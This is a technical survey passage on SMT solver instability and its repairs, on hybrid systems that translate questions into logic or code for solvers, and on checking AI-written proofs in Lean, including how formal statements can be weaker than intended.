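In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) took 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects and made variants of each by renaming symbols, shuffling the assertions (the statements in a query), or changing the seed behind the solver's random choices. The first two changes correspond to ordinary program edits, such as renaming a function or moving a lemma. They made 60 variants of each kind per query and gave the solver 60 seconds for each variant.

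By their definition, a query is unstable if the solver proves between 5% and 95% of its variants, or if the three kinds of change lead to different verdicts. They call a query unsolvable if the solver proves less than 5% of its variants. They did not label a query unstable if its successful variants took 48 seconds or more on average, since the failures might then reflect a tight time limit.

With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The share was 5.0% in the Dafny version of Komodo, a security monitor. It was only 0.52% in a second version of Komodo, which is limited to a logic where a solver can in principle settle every query. The second version has fewer features, but excluding the queries about one of the missing features lowered the Dafny version's share only to 4.27%. These numbers probably understate how much instability programmers encounter, because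 developers had fixed the most troublesome proofs before the projects were finished.

When Zhou and colleagues retested two projects with longer time limits, up to 150 seconds, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Newer solvers were sometimes less stable. Between two versions of Z3 released in 2019 and 2020, 285 stable queries became unstable, and the team traced 192 of them to two small edits to Z3's code. Both edits concerned how Z3 orders the options in an "or", and one added eight lines and deleted two.

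In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (October 2026), Evans, Hansen and Shorter ran 60,000 forms of queries from sources other than program verifiers through Z3 and another leading solver, cvc5. The queries came from model checking, which looks for errors by building a finite model of a program; symbolic execution, which looks for errors by running a program on symbols instead of particular inputs; and an annual solver competition. "Hard" queries are ones that had timed out on at least one of the solvers. The table gives the share that were unstable.

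| Source of queries | Z3, random sample | Z3, hard | cvc5, random sample | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |

These percentages are not comparable with Mariposa's 2.6%. Evans and colleagues only shuffled assertions, but they also counted a query as unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the mean. Each percentage is based on 100 to 150 queries, so the 29% could be off by about 9 points either way. The link between instability and difficulty is better supported. Among queries that the solver finished in every order, those that took longer on average also varied more relative to that average. Some queries that took nearly 16 minutes in their original order took almost no time in their best order.

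### Irrelevant premises and single formulas

A verification query typically contains thousands of assertions, because the verifier includes everything the program might depend on. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, found that the solver's proof left 96% to more than 99% of the assertions in a typical query unused. They then deleted the unused assertions and repeated the stability test. Of 545 unstable queries, 78.3% became stable, and 99.5% of the queries that were already stable remained so.

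The team intervened directly by removing the suspected cause, and most of the instability disappeared. The result also shows that distractors can cause problems for solvers too, because they leave a valid proof intact but enlarge the space the solver has to search for it.

Some extra premises cause more instability than others. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared a successful variant of each unstable query with a failed one to see which "for every" formulas the solver had used too much or too little. The tool then edited one suspect formula at a time, either deleting it or supplying the particular instances that the successful proof had needed, and tested whether the query had become stable. A single edit stabilized 375 of 615 unstable queries (61%). In one case the cause was a function imported from an unrelated part of the codebase, which the programmer would have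 had little reason to suspect.

In about a fifth of the failed queries, the solver quickly returned "unknown", often in under a second. In the rest, it ran until time was up. Among Mariposa's queries, the median number of instances created was 4,587 for quick failures and 270,396 for timeouts. Apparently, the quick searches stop before reaching the instance they need, and the longer ones run out of time creating unneeded instances.

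### What the repairs achieved

Input normalisation is meant to undo the edit before the query reaches the solver. If every renamed or shuffled version of a query became the same text, the solver would treat them all alike. Amrollahi and colleagues prove that perfect normalisation is possible but at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from their labels, so they use an approximation that sorts the assertions by structure, ignoring names, then assigns new names in order and sorts again. This reduced variation in total running time for both Z3 and cvc5 in every group of queries they tested.

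The results were worse by Mariposa's measure. Zhou and colleagues report that normalisation reduced instability by 20% on one project and increased it by 76% on another, for an overall rise of 4%. Differences between the two measures may explain this. Mariposa also changes the random seed, and rewriting the input cannot remove that effect. Normalisation only makes the variants alike, so if the standard form suits the solver badly, a query that used to succeed half the time may now fail every time.

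Pruning aims to remove the irrelevant premises. The experiment with unused assertions needs a finished proof to identify them, so it isn't a practical repair. Shake, a tool built by Zhou and colleagues, instead estimates which assertions are relevant. It starts from the statement to be proved, adds assertions that share symbols with it, then assertions that share symbols with those, and drops the most distant ones. This reduced instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5. Because classical logic is monotonic, pruning can at worst remove a premise the proof needed.

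The most recent repair changes the solver itself. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, September 2026) describes a flaw in how solvers count the length of a chain of instances. For example, the formulas f(0) > 0, f(3) < 0 and "for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x)" contradict each other, because substituting 0, 1 and 2 for x shows that f(3) is positive. Solvers give each new term a depth, which is 1 for f(1) and 2 for f(2). If the depth limit is 3, the last step is just within it.

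In an extended version of the example, a second formula produces f(2) directly from f(0) but adds 3 to the depth because engineers consider it computationally demanding. If the solver uses this formula first, it records f(2) at depth 3. The last step would then bring the depth to 4, so the solver returns "unknown". If it goes through f(1) first, it finds the proof. The new method records the smallest depth at which each term has been reached so far, and keeps that record when the solver abandons a line of search.

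Cebeci and colleagues tested this on 55 of the 60 queries in Mariposa's "unstable core", which had been unstable in both old and new versions of Z3. Each query had 100 forms.

| Result over 5,500 forms | Old counting | New counting |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that returned "unknown" | 489 | 29 |
| Forms that timed out | 1,813 | 1,779 |
| Queries with both "unsat" and "unknown" among their forms | 27 | 4 |

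The 94% reduction in the abstract refers to the first row. Timeouts were initially nearly four times as common as the failures in that row and fell by only 2%, so most of the failures in this set remain. Z3 has included the new counting since version 5.0.

### A fundamental limit or fixable engineering

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that instability is tied to computational complexity. The worst cases of these problems take exponential time with every known method, and a solver is fast only when its heuristics lead it to a short path. A small change in the input can lead the solver to an exponentially longer path. On this view, engineers can reduce instability but should expect some to persist.

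Cebeci and colleagues accept that some instability may be unavoidable in general, but they conjecture that most of what users of today's verifiers experience comes from fixable engineering problems. They examined 11 unstable queries by hand and found a specific cause for each. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, which three patches fixed, and two because of unsuitable settings. The other three came from wrong expectations about how triggers behave, as in the query about A and B.

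One of the unsuitable settings caused failures that looked random. Dafny asked Z3 to confirm the values of several powers of 2, up to 2⁶⁴, from the rule that each power is twice the one before. Z3's limit on chains of instances was too low to unfold the rule 64 times, but it still succeeded whenever it happened to work on the smaller powers first, because it could reuse those steps. Doubling the limit made the query stable.

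Eleven queries can show that such causes exist, but not how common they are. Cebeci and colleagues chose examples that had puzzled them, cases developers had reported, and some of the simpler queries in Mariposa's benchmark, which may be the easiest to fix. Two other findings support the conjecture, though. Two small code changes accounted for two thirds of the queries that became unstable between the two versions of Z3, and one flaw in counting accounted for most of the "unknown" results in the unstable core. The conjecture has the least support so far for timeouts, which make up most of the failures and are what a complexity argument would predict.

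In *Sundance* (November 2026), Shah, Jones and colleagues state that no existing technique fully solves the problem of solver instability. They cite a recent Z3 upgrade that broke proofs in the standard library of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and in six projects built on it.

### Wrong answers from bugs

An unstable solver normally fails to answer, whereas a solver with a bug in its reasoning can give a wrong answer. Such a solver is unsound, even if the logic it was meant to implement is sound. A false "unsat" is the dangerous kind of wrong answer because it certifies a faulty program as correct.

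Automated testing has found many of these bugs. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su published a method called semantic fusion, which builds queries whose correct answer is known in advance. It can take two satisfiable queries, one about x and one about y, and combine them using a new variable z = x + y, replacing some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. The combined query must still be satisfiable, so a solver that returns "unsat" is wrong. Four months of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of them soundness bugs. Later that year the same researchers reported a simpler method that swaps operators, such as "<" for "≤", and compares the solvers' answers. A year of testing found 819 confirmed bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs.

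These counts, like the success rates of attacks on language models, don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, and developers fixed most of the bugs. But the results show that a solver's "unsat" can be wrong.

The remedy is to have the solver write a proof and let a separate, simpler program check it. Shah and colleagues say program verifiers don't currently do this, partly because writing proofs slows solvers down. On Dafny queries, Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute without proofs and 66.5% with them. Their solver, Sundance, writes a proof for every "unsat" answer and solved 73.7%. Across the whole evaluation, an independent checker confirmed all but one of Sundance's proofs, and it timed out on that one.

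### The same test on solvers and language models

Renaming and reordering are among the few tests that researchers have run on both kinds of system, and the two fail differently. When new names or a typo cause a language model to fail, it usually gives a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. The correct answer to all of Mariposa's queries is "unsat", so a wrong answer would be "sat". In Cebeci and colleagues' tests on 5,500 forms of the most unstable queries, the solver failed to complete many proofs, returning "unknown" or timing out, but it never returned "sat".

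Users can therefore see that a solver has failed, which they often can't with a language model, but they can't always see why. A programmer whose proof breaks after a harmless edit gets the same kind of message as one who has introduced a real error, and may spend hours looking for a mistake that isn't there. Instability came second in a ranking of more than 100 concerns that Amrollahi and colleagues compiled from interviews with people who use or build SMT solvers. A larger program hides the failure if it treats "unknown" as "no", as a rule base does under the closed-world assumption.

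The rates don't show which kind of system is more robust. Mariposa's queries came from projects that developers had already verified with Z3, so the solver was known to handle them. The queries had also already been translated into formal logic. A query that fails in only one of 60 variants doesn't count as unstable, so 2.6% isn't a worst-case figure. But a solver's failures are easier to attribute to the edit than those of a language model that samples its answers, because a solver with a fixed seed normally repeats the same search on the same input, apart from small differences in timing.

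The clearest difference is in what engineers can do about a failure. Cebeci and colleagues compared the logs of a successful run and a failed one, found the first step where they diverged, forced the runs to agree there, and repeated this until they found the cause. The work took several days per query, after months of training, and produced a patch that anyone can read. Patching a language model's internal vectors gives less direct guidance on repairs, and retraining the model on harmful paraphrases doesn't identify a faulty step to correct.

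## Hybrids that translate a problem into logic or code

Some hybrid systems use a language model to translate a question into logic or code, then use a solver or an interpreter to work out the answer. A language model accepts almost any wording but can reason badly, so these systems leave the reasoning to a program that is exact but accepts only formal input. The solver or interpreter never receives the original wording, so the system's robustness depends on how often an edit to the question spoils the translation.

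### The case for hybrids and the opposing view

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a simple example to argue for hybrids. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The network could copy new even numbers, but when given 1111 it typically returned 1110, because every number in its training set had ended in 0. A program that computes f(x) = x copies 1111 correctly because x is a variable, and the program applies the same operation to every value of x, including values it has never received before.

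Marcus thinks much everyday knowledge holds across cases that differ in their details. For example, a broken bottle leaks whatever its size, its colour or the drink it holds. He concluded that robust AI needs operations over variables. Since those operations don't explain how a system could learn anything, he wanted to combine them with neural networks.

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI a year earlier. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made progress for a while by building in human knowledge, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were closed-ended tasks, whereas common sense is open-ended. He also pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combines neural networks with a symbolic search tree.

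The two disagree less about translation hybrids than this exchange suggests. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a logic solver is a general search program with no built-in facts about the world. His argument therefore applies much more to Cyc's millions of handwritten assertions than to a theorem prover.

A good enough language model may not need the prover. Marcus quoted OpenAI's GPT-2, which gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined. He predicted that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". But in Kutakh's *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got 97.9% of school arithmetic problems right by writing out its reasoning, with no solver. Marcus could reply that such systems have learned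 the kind of internal models he meant, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, propose keeping the symbolic program but prompting a large general model to supply its input, instead of training a special network for this as many earlier hybrids did. The specially trained networks still did better on three of the five benchmarks, though the gap narrowed as the general models grew. But when the team added slight noise to images of handwritten arithmetic, accuracy fell by 21 points for the trained hybrid and 6 for the prompted one. The symbolic program therefore doesn't by itself determine how robust a hybrid is.

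### From sentences to a proof

Two systems from 2023, LINC and Logic-LM, translate with a prompted language model. Suppose the premises are "Every dog barks" and "Rex is a cute dog", and the system must decide whether "Rex barks" is true, false or uncertain. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The prompt gives the language model a few solved examples, followed by the new problem.
2. The model writes a formula for each sentence: ∀x (Dog(x) → Barks(x)), then Dog(rex) ∧ Cute(rex), and finally Barks(rex) for the conclusion.
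3. A parser checks the syntax. It rejects the translation if a bracket is missing or if a predicate takes one argument in one formula and two in another.
4. The prover answers "true" if it can derive Barks(rex) from the premises, "false" if it can derive the opposite, and "uncertain" if it can derive neither.

Logic-LM sends the error message from a rejected translation back to the language model for correction. LINC requests ten translations, ignores any that don't run, and takes a majority vote of the rest. If three of the ten contain syntax errors, five lead to "true" and two to "uncertain", LINC answers "true".

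A translation can also run without errors and still be wrong. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, describe a common mistake in which the model writes "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another. The prover treats the two as unrelated and can't complete the proof. The language model has created the same gap that a rule base has when it lacks an entry for "hound". Voting helps only if most of the ten translations avoid the mistake.

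*LINC* (2023) reported significant gains over purely neural methods in nearly every setting. It also found that the hybrid made very different mistakes from chain of thought, so the two might complement each other.

### An accuracy formula

Three numbers determine how well such a system does. Let e be the share of questions with a translation that runs, a the accuracy on those questions, and g the accuracy of whatever the system falls back on for the others. Then

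accuracy = e·a + (1 − e)·g

If 70% of a system's translations of yes-or-no questions run, 90% of those give the right answer, and the system guesses at random on the other 30% of questions, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the fallback can matter. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, Logic-LM with GPT-4 produced a working translation 32.6% of the time, and 60.0% of those translations gave the right answer. With no fallback, g is zero and the accuracy is 19.6%. GPT-4's chain of thought scored 35.1% on the same test, so using it as the fallback should give 0.196 + 0.674 × 0.351, or about 43%, which matches the reported 43.04%. More than half of that hybrid's correct answers therefore came from the language model's own reasoning.

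The fallback also affects how robust a hybrid appears. If an edit lowers e by d without changing a or g, accuracy falls by d(a − g). When a is 0.9, a ten-point drop in e lowers accuracy by 4 points if the fallback is a coin toss, but by only 1.5 points if the fallback is right 75% of the time.

### Implausible nouns

Bansal and colleagues tested LINC on 81 logic problems in which earlier researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones. They call the new versions counterfactual because the premises conflict with common knowledge. The correct answers stay the same. They gave every method eight worked examples and took the majority answer from ten attempts. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the nouns were replaced.

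| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

The swap significantly reduced the accuracy of direct answers with all five models, but it did not significantly reduce LINC's accuracy with any of them. However, LINC was never more accurate than chain of thought, before or after the swap. With Mistral, chain of thought lost 26 points and was still 5 points more accurate than LINC. With Gemma and the two Qwen models, chain of thought's accuracy hardly changed either, so LINC was not clearly more robust, and after the swap it was about 16 to 23 points less accurate than chain of thought.

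The test has only 81 problems, so each one is worth 1.2 points. LINC's largest drop was four problems, and a test this small could miss a true drop of several points. But chance can't explain the contrast with direct answering. After the swap, Mistral got 33 fewer problems right when answering directly and 3 fewer with LINC.

The errors also differed in kind. With Qwen2.5 7B, about a fifth of the direct answers flipped from "true" to "false" after the swap. LINC's answers hardly changed, and its errors tended to be "uncertain", which is usually a safer mistake. But "uncertain" is also the correct answer to some of these problems, so a user can't tell a real gap in the premises from a lost connection between "CuteDog" and "Dog".

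LINC's low accuracy seems to come more from translations that run but misstate the problem than from translations that fail to run. On a larger set of 204 problems, 17% of Qwen2.5 7B's translations failed to run, but with ten attempts per problem, few problems would have been left without a working translation. LINC still scored only 58%. Bansal and colleagues then added step-by-step explanations to the example translations. This raised accuracy on the larger set by 1 to 10 points, depending on the model, but chain of thought still scored higher with all five models.

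### Distractors and negations

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested a hybrid modelled on Logic-LM with seven language models and 520 yes-or-no questions. They put up to four distractors in front of each problem. The distractors were facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", and tautologies such as "True is not false". In the main comparison, the hybrid translated each problem once and answered at random if the translation didn't run.

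The average accuracy of direct answers and chain of thought stayed at 73–74% when distractors were added. The hybrid was about as accurate as those methods on the original questions, but distractors lowered its accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Wikipedia facts had little effect, apparently because the language models left most of them out of the translation. Logical statements lowered accuracy more, and the drop grew with each one added. Tautologies often led a model to write symbols for "true" and "false" that the required notation didn't include.

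The random fallback accounts for much of this loss. When the distractors were logical statements, the share of GPT-4o mini's translations that ran fell from 98% to 74%, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. By the formula, about 8 of those 11 points come from coin tosses replacing working translations. Only 4% of the smallest Gemma model's translations ran, so its score of 52% is almost entirely due to chance.

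A better fallback could have reversed the result for some models. For Llama 3.1 70B with logical distractors, e was 0.70 and a was 0.80. With a coin toss as the fallback, these values give the reported 71%. The same model scored 76% with chain of thought. If it did equally well on the questions whose translations failed, using chain of thought as the fallback would have given about 79%, more than either method alone. Hoppe and colleagues chose random answers to keep the comparison clean, which makes sense for studying translation, but few engineers would use random answers in a product.

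Their other test added a negation to a premise, for instance making all men immortal. They also call this counterfactual, but unlike Bansal and colleagues' noun swaps, it reverses the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average for direct answers, chain of thought and the hybrid. With GPT-4o mini, the hybrid fell from 84% to 64%. Since 99% of its translations still ran, almost all of the loss came from well-formed formulas that misstated the problem. With a different logical notation, the drop was only 12 points.

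Part of the loss may be unrelated to negation. The correct answer to 340 of the 520 original questions was "no", so a system that always answered "no" would score 65%. The negated set had 160 questions, split evenly between "yes" and "no", and the same system would score 50% on it. Any method that was biased towards "no" would have lost accuracy even if it handled every negation correctly.

### Why the two studies disagree

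The hybrid looks robust in one study and fragile in the other mainly because the edits affect different stages. Translation removes the meaning of nouns, so the proof is the same whether a predicate is called Dog or Teapot, although renaming can trigger solver instability. A language model that reasons in words still processes the meaning of "teapot" at every step, and its associations with the word can lead it to a familiar but wrong conclusion.

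A hybrid system has to translate distractor sentences along with the relevant ones, whereas a model reasoning in words can ignore them. In classical logic, an extra premise can't undo a proof, but this guarantee covers only formulas that reach the prover, and a single malformed formula can make the parser reject the whole set. If the model translates each sentence into valid syntax 97% of the time, independently, a five-sentence problem runs 86% of the time, and adding four distractor sentences lowers that to 76%.

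Negations are harder still, because the correct proof depends on them. The translator must write that men are immortal even though its training makes the opposite far more probable, and the prover cannot detect the error if it fails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) and *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) both found that paraphrasing a problem can also change the quality of its translation into a proof language.

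This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tried the other's edits. Their systems also differed. Bansal and colleagues took a vote over ten translations, which would have produced an answer to many of the questions that Hoppe and colleagues' system answered by random guessing.

### Programs in place of formulas

For arithmetic, the language model can write a program instead of logical formulas. Researchers call this a program-aided language model (PAL), after a 2023 system by Luyu Gao and colleagues. For the problem in which Maya buys 4 trays of 6 seedlings and gives away 5, the model might write `return 4 * 6 - 5`, and Python would compute 19.

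Having the model write a program makes it less vulnerable to difficult arithmetic. Kutakh reports that when Gao and colleagues replaced the numbers in school math problems with much larger ones, accuracy dropped by 14.3% with programs and by about 70% with chain of thought. The answer will still be wrong if the model misreads the problem. For example, if three of Maya's seedlings are a little short and the model mistakenly subtracts them by writing `return 4 * 6 - 5 - 3`, Python returns 16 instead of 19.

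The 2024 benchmark GSM-Plus, which altered school problems in eight ways, measured both effects on the models of that time. Kutakh reports that changing the numbers lowered performance by 11.8% with programs and 14.0% with chain of thought. As in Hoppe and colleagues' study, irrelevant information lowered performance more when the model had to translate the problem, by 40.6–43.9% with programs compared with 31.8–39.4% with chain of thought.

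In May 2026 Kutakh compared three methods on Claude Haiku 4.5, using 1,000 pairs of original problems and GSM-Symbolic versions with new names and numbers. The model used chain of thought, wrote a single program (as in PAL), or wrote code one step at a time, receiving the result of each step before writing the next. In the table, a problem "broke" if the model solved only the original and was "fixed" if it solved only the new version.

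| Method | Original | New version | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Chain of thought did slightly better, but the p-value was 0.096, so differences this large would arise about one time in ten if the methods were equally robust. The test also overstates the evidence for a real difference, because it treats the 1,000 problems as independent when they come from at most 100 templates. One template supplied about half of the gap between programs and chain of thought. Both code methods failed 9 of its 11 new versions, while chain of thought failed 2.

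That problem is also ambiguous. Allan has 40 cannolis, buys 60 more, and buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The number of cannolis could be the 40 he had, the 60 he bought or the 100 he ended up with. The code methods may just have used a different reading.

Another problem suggests that some answers marked wrong are correct. Pat is filling a flower bed 111 feet long with flowers that grow 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 plants, and more cost $6 each. Each plant and the gap beside it take up 2.5 feet, so the bed has room for 44 plants, and the 27 she needs to buy cost $162. All three methods gave about $162, which Kutakh attributes to a misunderstanding by the model because the answer key gives $342. The key's answer follows only if each plant takes up 1.5 feet in total.

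Code execution therefore did not measurably improve robustness here, but every score was at least 95%, which left little room for improvement. Kutakh also points out that GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training ended. Any memorised solutions would probably have helped chain of thought more than code. The prompt for single programs made the model start writing code immediately, whereas in practice a model can reason first and then decide whether it needs Python.

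### Repairing and pruning translations

Sending error messages back to the model is the simplest way to try to improve its translations, but it mostly fixes errors that stop them from running, not errors in meaning. Hoppe and colleagues found that it reduced syntax errors without consistently raising accuracy. In a preliminary test by Bansal and colleagues, more translations ran after such repairs, but accuracy fell. In the formula, e rises while a stays low or drops.

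Ni and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o show how low *a* can be. On the law school questions, with one translation per question, two rounds of repair raised the share of translations that ran from 88% to 97%, but fewer than half of those that ran gave the right answer. Accuracy was 46% after the second round and 37% after a third. Fewer than 3% of questions still needed repair by then, so the repairs can't explain the drop, and it must be due to variation between runs.

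Their own method, Draft-and-Prune, uses the solver to discard translations that run but are probably wrong:

1. The language model drafts a plan in ordinary language, listing the people or objects involved and how it will express each condition.
2. It writes a program from the plan and gets up to two chances to repair errors.
3. The solver tests each answer option against the program.
4. The system discards the program unless exactly one option fits.
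5. After 20 independent attempts, the remaining programs vote.

If the model leaves out a condition, several options may fit, and if it adds a false one, possibly none will. The system can detect both cases without knowing the right answer, so it can filter out those programs. With GPT-4, voting over 20 programs reached 45.1% accuracy without this filter and 78.4% with it. More votes alone would not have achieved this, since accuracy without the filter had almost stopped rising after ten programs.

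The filter depends on the exam's guarantee that each question has exactly one correct option. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, a translation that omits a "not" still yields one clear answer, so the filter would accept it. On three easier benchmarks, where accuracy was already above 98%, the filter made almost no difference. The method uses about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o. Twenty chains of thought use about 40,000, though voting over them scored only 38%.

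Draft-and-Prune's failures are often visible. With GPT-4o, it missed 50 of 230 questions. In 24 of those, it had discarded every program, so it could have reported that it had no answer. In the other 26, it gave a wrong answer.

### Stronger language models

Draft-and-Prune helps less when the language model already reasons well. It raised DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% to 93.8% on the law school questions, but Kimi K2.5, a newer model, scored 95.7% with chain of thought and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. Ni and colleagues found that the answer key was wrong for 8 of the 230 questions and that another question didn't match its own text. A perfect reasoner would therefore score about 96%, so this test can no longer show whether a solver helps the strongest models. The team also didn't alter the wording of the questions, so they measured gains in accuracy but not in robustness.

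Solvers keep a clearer advantage in tasks that require checking many combinations. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) reports results on tasks based on content-moderation policies with 6 to 21 conditions, such as whether a message targets a group. In one task, a model had to decide whether a message broke the policy. Accuracy improved when the model judged each condition and a solver combined the judgements, but the improvement shrank as models got stronger. In another, the model had to list every combination of conditions that would break the policy, and GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that the solver Z3 could list. Some of that gap may reflect the length of the list more than the quality of the reasoning, since 21 yes-or-no conditions have about two million combinations.

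Splitting a text into conditions can also make a system more fragile. Oh and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o misjudged one condition and the solver carried the error into the final answer, although the same model answered correctly when it read the whole text at once. On one legal task, about whether a company had disclosed a certification, their hybrid scored 33% and ordinary prompting scored 72%. The hybrid scored 1 to 11 points higher than ordinary prompting on four other legal tasks.

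## Hybrids that check a model's output with a proof checker

In another kind of hybrid, the language model proposes a complete answer and an exact program accepts or rejects it. The model does the hard part, since checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a translation hybrid such as LINC, by contrast, the model only restates the question in logic, and a solver finds the answer. For mathematics, the checking program is often the proof checker Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), and mathematicians have since used it to check major proofs.

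### How Lean rejects a wrong proof

In Lean, the argument about Rex looks like this:

```
theorem rex_barks (Animal : Type) (Dog Barks : Animal → Prop) (rex : Animal)
    (rule : ∀ x, Dog x → Barks x) (fact : Dog rex) : Barks rex :=
  rule rex fact
```

Everything before `:=` states the theorem. The first line introduces animals, two properties and an animal called `rex`. The second line names the premises, `rule` ("all dogs bark") and `fact` ("Rex is a dog"), and then gives the conclusion, `Barks rex`. The last line is the proof, which applies `rule` to `rex` and then to `fact`.

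Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves. Its kernel, the program that does the final check, works out the type of the proposed proof and compares it with the conclusion. `rule rex` has the type `Dog rex → Barks rex`, and applying it to `fact` gives a proof of type `Barks rex`, which matches the conclusion. If a model proposes `fact` alone, Lean rejects it because its type is `Dog rex`. Lean also rejects `rule rx fact`, because nothing called `rx` exists.

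A brittle model therefore needs more attempts to find a proof, but it doesn't produce false theorems. Suppose a model proves a theorem on half of its attempts, and a clumsy rewording of its instructions cuts that to a tenth. If the attempts are independent, it now needs ten on average instead of two, but Lean still accepts only correct proofs. If every attempt fails, the user knows that the model hasn't found a proof.

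A model can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, or add its own axioms. The command `#print axioms` exposes both by listing the assumptions behind a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it, and mentions that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. It also reports on 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

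### Statements that are easier than intended

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds whenever a and b are at least 0. If a model writes the premises in Lean as 1 ≤ a and 1 ≤ b, Lean will still accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = 0.5. A version that requires only a + b ≥ 0 is also provable, partly because Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0. For a = 10 and b = −1, it reduces to 0 ≤ 4.5, which is true but has nothing to do with the original inequality.

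*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives two more mistranslations, both of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. The other swaps "there is" and "for every", so it claims only that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean gives some protection against the first mistake, because a false statement has no proof, but none against the second. A system that keeps whatever Lean accepts will tend to favour statements that are too easy.

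This also happens in real projects. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten parts of a project that seeks faster ways to multiply large integers. The project's platform listed five as proved, but two of those covered only special cases with fixed constants.

Language models can help with such audits, though not reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's positive verdicts were for weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that did have a formal version. It is safer for a person to approve the formal statement first and for an existing tool to confirm that the model has proved exactly that statement.

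### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

One of the design's major successes came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The problem, open since the late 1970s, was whether additions and multiplications alone can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The permanent is the determinant with its minus signs changed to plus signs, so for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such method, although the determinant does.

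Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof shows the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power nᵏ, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n).

Lean guaranteed that each formal theorem follows from the definitions in its file and Lean's axioms. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. People still had to judge whether the formal theorem stated VP ≠ VNP with the usual definitions and no added conditions. Some mistakes in the statement would have made a proof impossible. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement that included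 those systems would be false. But if the model had limited the theorem to a narrower class of calculations, Lean would have accepted a proof of the weaker result.

Judging the statement takes far less work than checking the proof. The Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) says Anthropic's proof has 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines. A reader needs to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses. As Mickus and Petkevičius explain, an odd lemma inside an accepted proof can't make the theorem false.

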